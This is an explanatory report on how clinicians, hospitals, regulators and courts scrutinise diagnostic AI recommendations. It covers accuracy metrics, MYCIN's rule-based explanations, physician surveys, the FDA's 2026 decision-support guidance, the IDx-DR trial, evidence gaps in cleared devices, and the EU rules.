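# How AI diagnostic recommendations are challenged and defended in clinical practice

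## Who questions a diagnostic AI, and why accuracy does not settle the matter

A diagnostic AI is software that takes in data about a patient and names, ranks or rules out a disease. The person who receives this diagnostic recommendation then has to act, for example by ordering a biopsy, starting an antibiotic or sending the patient home. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 physicians in which the share using AI in some form rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024.

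The tools come in three main kinds. Image readers mark what looks abnormal in a scan, slide or photograph. For example, a triage program for chest X-rays in primary care gives the doctor an early indication of whether a film is normal. Risk scores combine data from the health record, such as age, laboratory values and blood pressure, into a number. In an intensive care unit, a high number can set off an alert that a patient is getting worse. The newest kind is the large language model (LLM), a general text-producing model. If a doctor types in that a 35-year-old has had three weeks of fever, night sweats and weight loss, the model will produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of candidate diseases, perhaps with tuberculosis and lymphoma near the top and an argument for each.

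### Who asks, and what they need to know

Doctors have to decide whether to act on an AI's output for a particular patient, and they tend to want the same information about it that they would want about a blood test. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor wanted the sensitivity, the specificity and "the gold standard we are comparing against". Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also asked about the training data and whether those data represent the patients they see.

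A hospital buys the system for thousands of patients, so it needs to know how the system performs on its own equipment and population, what the tool does to the working day, and who will notice if it gets worse. The regulator decides whether a maker may sell the system, and for what use. It needs evidence for the maker's claims, and that evidence is often thinner than a doctor might assume. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites an analysis of 521 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized, of which only 22 had a randomized trial behind them. (Whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation also affects how US law treats the software.)

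Patients mostly want to know who is in charge. In the focus groups of *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all but three participants would choose a radiology practice that used AI to investigate a suspected serious neurological disease, provided that the radiologist, together with the referring physician, stayed responsible for the final diagnosis.

A court is the last to question a diagnostic recommendation, and it does so in retrospect. It has to establish what the system displayed, what the clinician knew about the system's limits, and whether a careful doctor would have followed or overruled the recommendation. Clinicians are far from sure how a court would decide. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, an international survey, found that only 41.6% of respondents felt that responsibilities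 and liabilities were clear.

Clinical scrutiny of a recommendation consists of all these questions, whether they come before or after someone acts on it. Makers usually answer them with an accuracy figure.

### What "90% accurate" means

Take an invented system that flags one disease. A hospital runs it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 (10%) have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
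|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 90 (false alarms) | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 (missed) | 810 (true negatives) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classifies correctly, here 90 plus 810 out of 1,000, which is also 90%.

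A doctor looking at a flag needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Here it is 90 out of 180, so half the flags are wrong. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease, is 810 out of 820, or almost 99%. These measures are easy to confuse. One doctor using the X-ray program was reassured by its high sensitivity that a film reported as normal most likely was normal. She needed the negative predictive value, which also depends on the specificity and on how common the disease is among her patients.

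Now replace the system with one that never flags anyone. It misses all 100 sick patients and gets all 900 healthy ones right, so its accuracy is 90% too. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If *p* is the share of patients who are sick, then

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

When *p* is 10%, specificity counts nine times as much as sensitivity toward accuracy. The invented system scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9, and the useless one, which never flags anyone, scores 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1, so both are 90% accurate. The problem is worse for rarer diseases. If 1% of patients are sick, the invented system is still 90% accurate, but out of 1,000 patients it flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so about one flag in twelve is right. The useless system's accuracy rises to 99%.

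All these figures also assume that somebody knows who is really sick. The columns of the table come from a reference standard, which is the test, follow-up or expert verdict that a study treats as the truth. This is the gold standard that the X-ray doctor asked about.

### What remains open

Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately reveals when a system never flags anyone. But even if the 90% figures are honestly reported and well measured, it is still unclear whether they hold for the patients in this clinic, whether the system bases its answers on the right evidence, whether doctors decide better with it than without it, and whether anyone can find a mistake and correct it.

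Accuracy figures describe the patients studied and may not apply to others. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool designed to estimate the risk of breast cancer recurrence in patients who had completed curative treatment. When others used it to choose the initial treatment, its recommendations were inadequate. The software had not malfunctioned, but these patients were at an earlier point in their illness than those it was designed for.

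A high accuracy score can also be weak evidence that a system recognizes disease. Suppose the invented system reads chest X-rays, and the hospital that supplied the training images X-rayed its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. The system could learn to recognize the portable machine. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the disease. Testing the system on more images from the same hospital would not reveal this, because the shortcut works on those images too and the score would stay at 90%.

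An accurate system can also fail to improve decisions, or make them worse. If the doctors in the table's example grew tired of false alarms and dismissed half the flags at random, they would miss 45 of the 90 patients the system had correctly found. The sensitivity of doctor and system together would drop to 45%, though the system's own sensitivity would not change. The opposite failure is automation bias, which means following automated advice when it is wrong or missing what it fails to flag. In the anaesthesia and intensive care survey, 81.4% of respondents feared that staff would in time accept AI recommendations without reflection. The figure records a fear rather than observed behaviour, but the software's accuracy alone cannot rule that behaviour out.

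Mistakes are hard to find because the ten missed patients received the same output as 810 healthy ones, and nothing distinguishes them on the day. A human colleague might have hesitated over some of them. A radiologist in the prostate cancer study complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Contestability, the practical ability of a clinician or patient to question a recommendation and have it reviewed, depends on things outside the model: what the screen displays, what the hospital records, and whom a doctor can call.

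### MYCIN, a program that could show its reasons

These issues go back at least to the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on serious infections and which antibiotics to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of rules supplied by experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints one of them, Rule 009. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria, a genus that includes a common cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

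MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude an identity, then for the facts those rules needed, then for rules that could supply those facts. When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor for it. It recorded every goal, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded.

That record made explanation possible. In the sample session that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is working on in English, separating the conditions already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) from the one still missing. Under this rule, if it is also established that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a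 family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moves one step up the chain and shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism. HOW moves down the chain to show the source of an established condition. MYCIN prints a reference to Rule 027 for the oxygen finding, and "You said so" with the number of the question for the gram-negative finding.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the commands began as a debugging aid, when Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, added one that displayed the current rule in computer code. The group then realized that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician. The chapter's other reason for providing explanations still applies. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand why a consultant's advice is appropriate, and sometimes need persuading that it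 is.

The great merit of printing a rule as an explanation was that the program had actually used that rule. The Stanford group itself described the limits of this approach. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, point out that the rules often left out the underlying mechanism. A rule might recommend two antibiotics together without mentioning that each strengthens the other. A doctor had to call up every rule involved to follow the whole argument, and a student got the same text as a specialist.

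MYCIN also performed well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty specialists and 62.5% for the best of them. This was a strong result by the standards of the time, though the sample was small and the test concerned treatment more than diagnosis.

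MYCIN gave expert-level advice and could explain its reasoning, but no hospital ever used it routinely. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's developers expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice or explanations. Most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. A session could take 30 minutes or an hour.

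In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey later listed seven things to show about such a program: doctors need it, it performs like an expert, doctors can use it, they choose to use it again, it changes how they manage patients, patients do better, and it is worth the money. They observed that most systems had been assessed only for expert performance.

### What physicians asked for, in 1981 and now

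The Stanford group had assumed that doctors wanted explanations, and in 1980 they tested this with a survey, reported in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981). They sent a questionnaire to physicians who had registered for a course on medical computing, and to 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors who had not. They received 146 replies, 85 from the first group and 61 from the second. In one part, the physicians rated 15 possible capabilities of a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

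In Teach and Shortliffe's survey, physicians gave their highest rating, 1.42, to a program's ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions. Being available at any time and place (1.14) and displaying an understanding of its own medical knowledge (0.99) came next. The demand that a program never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. Only the idea that such programs should become the standard for acceptable practice scored lower (−0.80). Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

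That claim goes a little further than the data. The only survey items about accuracy said that a program should *never* make an error, and a doctor can reject that as unrealistic while still caring a great deal whether the program is right 90% or 60% of the time. The survey does not compare explanation with ordinary accuracy. The sample also came almost entirely from around one university, 59% of the doctors outside the course did not reply, and hardly any of the physicians could have used the programs they were rating. The survey does support the conclusion that doctors did not expect perfection and wanted to be able to ask a fallible program for its reasons.

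Some forty years later, the emphasis has shifted. Mingels and her colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in Dutch academic and specialist hospitals in 2024, and published two papers. In the first, the clinicians asked which patients the model had learned from, how many there were, and whom the developers had left out. Several found little value in the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not a good model if the balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand.

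The second paper, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), revisits the same interviews. The clinicians cared more about knowing how to interpret and act on an output than about understanding the model's inner workings. They wanted to know where the model stops applying and how much weight to give its output against their own judgment. Some had found their own ways to probe it. One clinician would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed. This is a sensible test, but relying on the result is risky because the prediction describes 70-year-olds and nobody has checked that it holds for a fit 80-year-old.

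Only eight of the 26 clinicians the researchers invited took part, too few to represent the profession, and larger surveys have produced mixed results. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, had 2,708 Chinese physicians rank five attributes of an AI that prescribes drugs, with 1 as the top rank. Expediency averaged 1.9 and proven efficacy 2.0, well ahead of explainability at 3.5. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study on reading heart tracings, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. Yet 68.4% of the anaesthesia and intensive care staff would refuse a system whose decision rule was not transparently reproducible.

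Part of the spread must come from the different tasks and wordings. But doctors repeatedly want reasons when they disagree with the AI. Among the Chinese physicians, 47% stressed that the system must explain its recommendation when it conflicts with their own opinion. The interviewees in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* likewise wanted to understand the AI's reasoning when it differed from their assessment. Wallis and Shortliffe had already noted in 1981 that an explanation may persuade a doctor that unexpected advice is right. Experiments are needed to establish whether the explanations that current systems produce can do this.

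Otherwise, clinicians largely rely on other people to check these systems. Most of those in the Dutch interviews felt they lacked the expertise and resources to assess a system themselves, so they trusted its developers and the boards that approve it. They also reported little legal or organizational support when an output looks wrong. One wanted clear rules for establishing that a tool is reliable enough to use, similar to the phase 1, 2 and 3 studies that a new drug goes through.

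## Stating what the system is for, and which rules then apply

The maker of an AI diagnostic system has to state what the system is for before anyone can establish that it is reliable enough to use. Regulators call this statement the intended use, and it specifies what the system does, for which patients, and who will use it. Researchers need it to know what to test, and in the United States its wording can determine whether the regulator reviews the system at all.

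### An intended use that can be tested

Suppose the invented system, with its 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its maker could describe it as "an AI tool that helps clinicians find pneumonia earlier". No study could prove this description wrong. It applies equally well to a walk-in clinic and an intensive care unit, and if the system missed half the cases in one of them, the maker could reply that it still helped with the other half.

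A version that a study could contradict needs more detail:

| | Precise intended use |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who come to an emergency department with a cough or fever and are not on a ventilator |
| User | The emergency doctor who has examined the patient |
| Input | One frontal chest X-ray, taken with the patient standing at a fixed machine |
| Output | "Pneumonia suspected", "pneumonia not suspected" or "image not usable" |
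| Urgency | A result within ten minutes, for patients stable enough to wait for it |
| Next step | After a flag, the doctor looks at the film again before prescribing. Whatever the result, a radiologist reads the film within 24 hours |

A hospital can now see that the 90% figures do not cover patients X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. Researchers know whom to enrol, and they have to count the unusable images, which a maker might otherwise leave out. How much harm an error can do depends on how the hospital uses the software's result. As long as a radiologist reads every film within a day, a missed pneumonia usually delays treatment by some hours. If the hospital used the same software to decide which films a radiologist could skip, the miss might go unnoticed, and the maker would need far stronger evidence.

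A precise statement also makes it easier to notice when users stray from it, as they did with the breast cancer tool INFLUENCE.

### The US exemption for decision support

US law treats software intended for diagnosing disease as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that supports clinicians' decisions. The agency's current reading of the exemption is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January 2026. Guidance is not legally binding, but according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA's interpretation in practice dictates which products qualify. Exempt software must meet all four of these criteria:

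1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as practice guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
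4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The criteria concern what the maker *intends* the software to do, so a few words can change a product's legal status. One of the guidance's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate this program unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

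Under the first criterion, software that analyses medical images is a device. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and photographs of the skin as medical images, along with any other picture that software analyses for a medical purpose. The invented pneumonia system is therefore a device. It would still be a device if it gave the doctor only a ranked list of possible diagnoses, because the criterion concerns what goes into the software.

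Exempt software may work from medical information, which includes findings that someone has already put into words or numbers, such as a radiologist's report that mentions a suspicious lesion. A single glucose result from a laboratory is also medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA treats even five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable heart monitor as a pattern, though generally not the vital signs that a nurse takes at separate visits. The National Law Review article points out that the guidance does little to define the boundary between medical information and a pattern.

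The FDA gives mostly historical reasons for continuing to regulate software that analyzes images. The statute excludes such software from the exemption, and the agency has regulated it for many years. The division also makes some clinical sense, because a family doctor can judge whether a written report of low bone density supports a recommended bone scan, but may be unable to look at the scan itself and see the feature that triggered a software alert.

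Urgent uses fall outside the exemption because of the fourth criterion. A clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA adds that automation bias (examined later in this report) gets worse under time pressure. Software that detects sepsis or stroke from the health record and sounds an alarm is therefore a device, even though it doesn't analyze images. In 2022 the FDA placed urgency under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contained no such condition. The agency moved it to the fourth in January 2026, but the law firm Covington observes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent software has not changed and that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

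Software for patients and their carers does not qualify either, since the third criterion covers recommendations to professionals only.

### What the clinician must be able to check

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers provide four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- **Purpose and users.** The intended use, including which professionals the software is for and which patients.
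- **Inputs.** The medical information that the software needs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
- **Method, data and validation.** A plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. It should summarize the general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. It should describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether those data represent their own patients, and whether the maker followed good practice, for example by keeping development and validation data separate. It should also report the results of clinical validation studies, so that clinicians can see the likely performance and limits, including any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or highly variable.
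- **Knowns and unknowns about this patient.** Relevant patient-specific information in the output itself, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Makers can take another approach if it also lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA wants a plain-language account of the underlying sources even when the software is proprietary or complex. It also wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first, and warns against overloading the reader. Some developers may have to run usability tests to find out whether they have succeeded.

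The first three kinds of information can go in a document that is the same for every patient. The fourth has to change with each case. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. MYCIN could do something like this in the 1970s because it worked from written rules. A neural network has no such rules to show, so makers offer other explanations, and whether these accurately reflect how the network reached its result is a separate problem.

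One of the FDA's examples of software that does not qualify for the exemption is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It uses the medical record, including the radiologist's findings, and the decision is not urgent. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Despite the size of that training set, the program is still a device, because the clinician cannot find out which items from the record it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Presumably the maker could qualify the program for the exemption by disclosing this information.

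The FDA's recommendations on the fourth criterion set no minimum level of performance, so a program with a sensitivity of 60% could satisfy them by reporting that figure clearly. They also cover only what a clinician is able to review, and a busy clinician may never open the document.

### One answer instead of a list

Before 2026, a program that gave a doctor a single diagnosis or treatment failed the third criterion because the FDA read "recommendations" to mean a list of options. The agency still reads the statute this way, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

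Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, and it is weaker than an exemption. The FDA still considers the software a device and could start enforcing the device rules without any change in the law. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, states that single-recommendation software can now count as "non-device", which goes further than the FDA's text.

In the guidance's examples, a program may name one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. It may also reduce a differential diagnosis to one disease when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In each case a professional must consider the output before acting on it.

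Four products illustrate how the rules sort software in practice:

| Product | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program that gives a doctor a ranked list of diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Exempt, if the doctor can review its basis | It uses medical information and the decision is not urgent. If it names a single diagnosis, the FDA may choose not to enforce |
| The invented pneumonia system | Device | It analyses an image |
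| A sepsis alarm that works from the health record | Device | It gives a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision |
| The mammogram follow-up program | Device | The clinician cannot review its basis |

### A regulated device may be opaque

The maker of exempt software does not have to prove to the FDA that the software works, but clinicians must be able to check the basis for its recommendations. A regulated device can be lawful even if clinicians cannot follow how it reaches its recommendations, provided that its maker satisfies the FDA that it is safe and effective.

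IDx-DR is the best-known test of this arrangement. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. In April 2018, the FDA authorized it as the first AI in any field of medicine to give a diagnostic decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, if the photographs are good enough, the doctor gets one of two results: more than mild retinopathy was detected and the patient should be referred to an eye specialist, or it was not and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

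*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind this decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic photographs, and also took a scan of retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the system's result, and their majority verdict served as the reference standard. Before the trial, the system's maker, IDx, locked the software and discussed targets of above 85% sensitivity and above 82.5% specificity with the FDA.

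The system flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease and correctly passed 556 of the 621 who did not. The trial had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to include more serious disease. After correction for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, both above their targets. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. The system did flag all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form.

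Abràmoff and colleagues also accounted for the patients who were excluded from the analysis, which many studies do not. Of the 892 who completed every procedure, 33 got no result because the system rejected their photographs, and 40 had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in primary care to novice photographers, a reference standard that used better images than the system received, and a less selected group of patients. If the maker had reported only the laboratory figure, primary care doctors would have learned little about what to expect in their clinics.

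The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in *IDx-DR* by the consulting firm Innolitics, also describes a test of consistency. Three operators with two cameras put 24 patients through the whole procedure ten times each. For 23 of the patients, every result the system gave was the same. The summary also reports a positive predictive value of 73% in the trial. With the corrected sensitivity and specificity, that value would be about 51% in a clinic where only 10% of patients had the disease.

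The authorization came with narrow limits. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for photographs from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. Doctors must not use it to look for glaucoma or other eye diseases, and they must refer or retest any patient for whom it gives no result. The FDA also wrote general conditions for later devices of the same type, now in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, the online text of the federal regulations. Makers must:

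- measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals;
- test how much results vary with the user and the camera;
- provide training and test whether it works;
- define in advance which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness (approved plans for updates come up again under monitoring);
- give users a summary of the clinical results and a description of the patients and setting.

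None of these conditions requires the system to show a doctor why it flagged a particular eye. The maker must describe the algorithm fully in its software documentation, but the doctor gets a result and a record of how often such results were right.

Trust in IDx-DR also rests partly on how it works. It has separate detectors for the typical signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a further algorithm combines their outputs. The FDA noted in its summary that the system is designed to analyse features that matter to a retina specialist.

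The disease also makes errors easier to tolerate. According to Innolitics' copy of the summary, the agency reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a missed case, and that a false alarm leads to an eye examination the patient should have every year anyway. The same 87% sensitivity would be much harder to defend in a system that ruled out strokes, which would have no such margin for error.

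### How much evidence devices disclose

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IDx-DR took the more demanding De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device and requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that the 510(k) pathway can allow gaps in evidence to pass from one device to the next.

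A search for registered trials behind all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025 found 34 trials. Of these, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as the main endpoint. Only three measured something that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summary pages. But even if it missed nine trials out of ten, most devices would still have none.

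The public summaries often lack the basic facts a clinician needs to judge an accuracy figure. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 analysis of 691 devices, found that the summaries omitted the study design for 46.7% of devices, the sample size for 53.3% and the number of study sites for 81.6%. Only 4.5% reported patient demographics, so a hospital that wanted to compare the study population with its own patients would usually have to ask the manufacturer.

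Evidence of explainability is rarer still. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) checked summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, including fairness, robustness and explainability. Of the 519 summaries in their main analysis, 57.6% contained evidence of robustness, such as repeat tests or tests on different equipment. Only 18 (3.5%) contained evidence of explainability, even though a highlighted image region counted. No summary covered all six principles, and more recent summaries were not significantly more complete overall.

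These percentages may overstate the evidence for the devices. Salih and colleagues started with 1,105 summaries and excluded 586 because they found no relevant evidence in them. If those 586 contained none, the share of all 1,105 with any evidence of explainability falls to 1.6%. But a maker may have run tests that its summary omits, since the FDA sees material that the public does not. A hospital can conclude from "FDA-cleared" only that the agency was satisfied, often for reasons the hospital cannot inspect.

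In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices. Makers or regulators had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. The threefold difference between the first two groups shrinks after accounting for other features, especially whether the product includes hardware. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated the risk of recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without. There were only 43 recalls in all, and the uncertainty around both estimates was large. The study gives a reason to ask for clinical evidence, but it cannot establish that a lack of evidence caused the recalls.

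### Where large language models fit

An LLM that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from a typed case history looks like a candidate for the exemption because it receives no image or signal and can offer a ranked list. The tool no longer qualifies if the doctor uploads a photograph of a rash or if it is meant for patients.

The fourth criterion is difficult for a general-purpose LLM to meet. Clinicians are supposed to be able to judge whether the data behind the software represent their patients, but an LLM learned mostly from text with no defined patient population. It can also give fluent reasons for a diagnosis that may not reflect how it reached that diagnosis. The FDA has not stated how such a tool could comply. Covington notes that the January guidance, which the agency had announced as focused on AI, does not address the subject.

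In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs, and took comments until 19 October. The paper proposes rating a function's risk on one scale for what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and on another for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Evaluation before sale would loosely follow how doctors train and qualify, with benchmark tests first and then confirmation in clinical use.

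The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is not yet even a draft policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has left open which generative AI functions count as devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA does make clear that a company that builds a device on somebody else's model must itself evaluate the finished device. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. For earlier kinds of AI, it took years to get from a discussion paper in 2019 to its main guidance documents, so LLM makers may have to wait.

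The FDA has cleared at least one product with an LLM in it. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance of UpDoc, a prescription app for managing insulin, to 23 December 2025. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the LLM only conducts the conversation with the patient. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, under a treatment plan set by the patient's doctor. This design is a way to get an LLM through regulation, but it offers little help to a company whose LLM proposes the diagnosis itself.

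### The argument over the looser US policy

Supporters of the 2026 changes have a good point about lists of options. Covington argues that the old policy seemed to require developers to offer several options for every case, even when good practice allowed only one. Adding implausible diagnoses to a list does not make a doctor safer. The National Law Review article recounts that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, was among those who worried that developers would deliberately limit their products' abilities to avoid costly regulation. Martin Makary, who led the agency when it issued the new guidance, wanted the agency not to hinder tools that doctors find useful.

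Cooley goes further and questions the remaining restrictions on urgent software. It argues that doctors make time-sensitive decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. This is a fair criticism of the footnote, but experiments can test whether clinicians follow wrong advice, and there are far more recent ones than the FDA cites.

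The main objection is that some errors will now reach patients through software that no regulator has examined. *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes a commentator named Lotter on both sides of the trade-off. An LLM could draft a wrong recommendation that the clinician fails to catch. A risk calculator of a kind the FDA used to regulate could contain a bug or perform badly.

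The condition that only one option be clinically appropriate is also a weaker safeguard for diagnosis than for treatment. If a patient's disease is known and a guideline prescribes one drug, anyone can check that the software named the right one. In diagnosis, the doctor is still trying to find out whether the alternatives are highly improbable. Software that settles too early on the wrong disease will also misjudge how improbable the others are, and it will display one answer where the old policy would have required a list. The FDA has not explained how it will judge whether an answer was the only appropriate one, and it issued the guidance without first asking for public comment.

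Regulation has often produced little public evidence, so clinicians may lose less than the critics fear when the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements. But makers of regulated devices also have to report malfunctions and injuries to the agency. Without enforcement, that duty presumably lapses in practice too, and a hospital would have to detect repeated errors by itself. The policy therefore seems well suited to software that applies a published guideline, and much riskier for software that reaches a diagnosis through steps nobody can retrace.

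### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no version of the US exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Before selling such software, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that assesses devices. The program that lists diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values would normally need this certificate, even though it could be exempt in the United States.

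The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. As Salih and colleagues note, it classes medical devices among high-risk AI systems and sets requirements for transparency, accountability and human oversight. In practice, this covers AI devices that need a notified body. The maker must give hospitals instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret or disregard its output, or stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to competent, trained staff, who must also be aware of automation bias.

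These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). From August 2028, a device maker in the EU will have to provide both clinical evidence and transparency. However, the Act does not require a reason for every output, so a system like IDx-DR could probably comply with clear instructions and a doctor who is free to overrule it.

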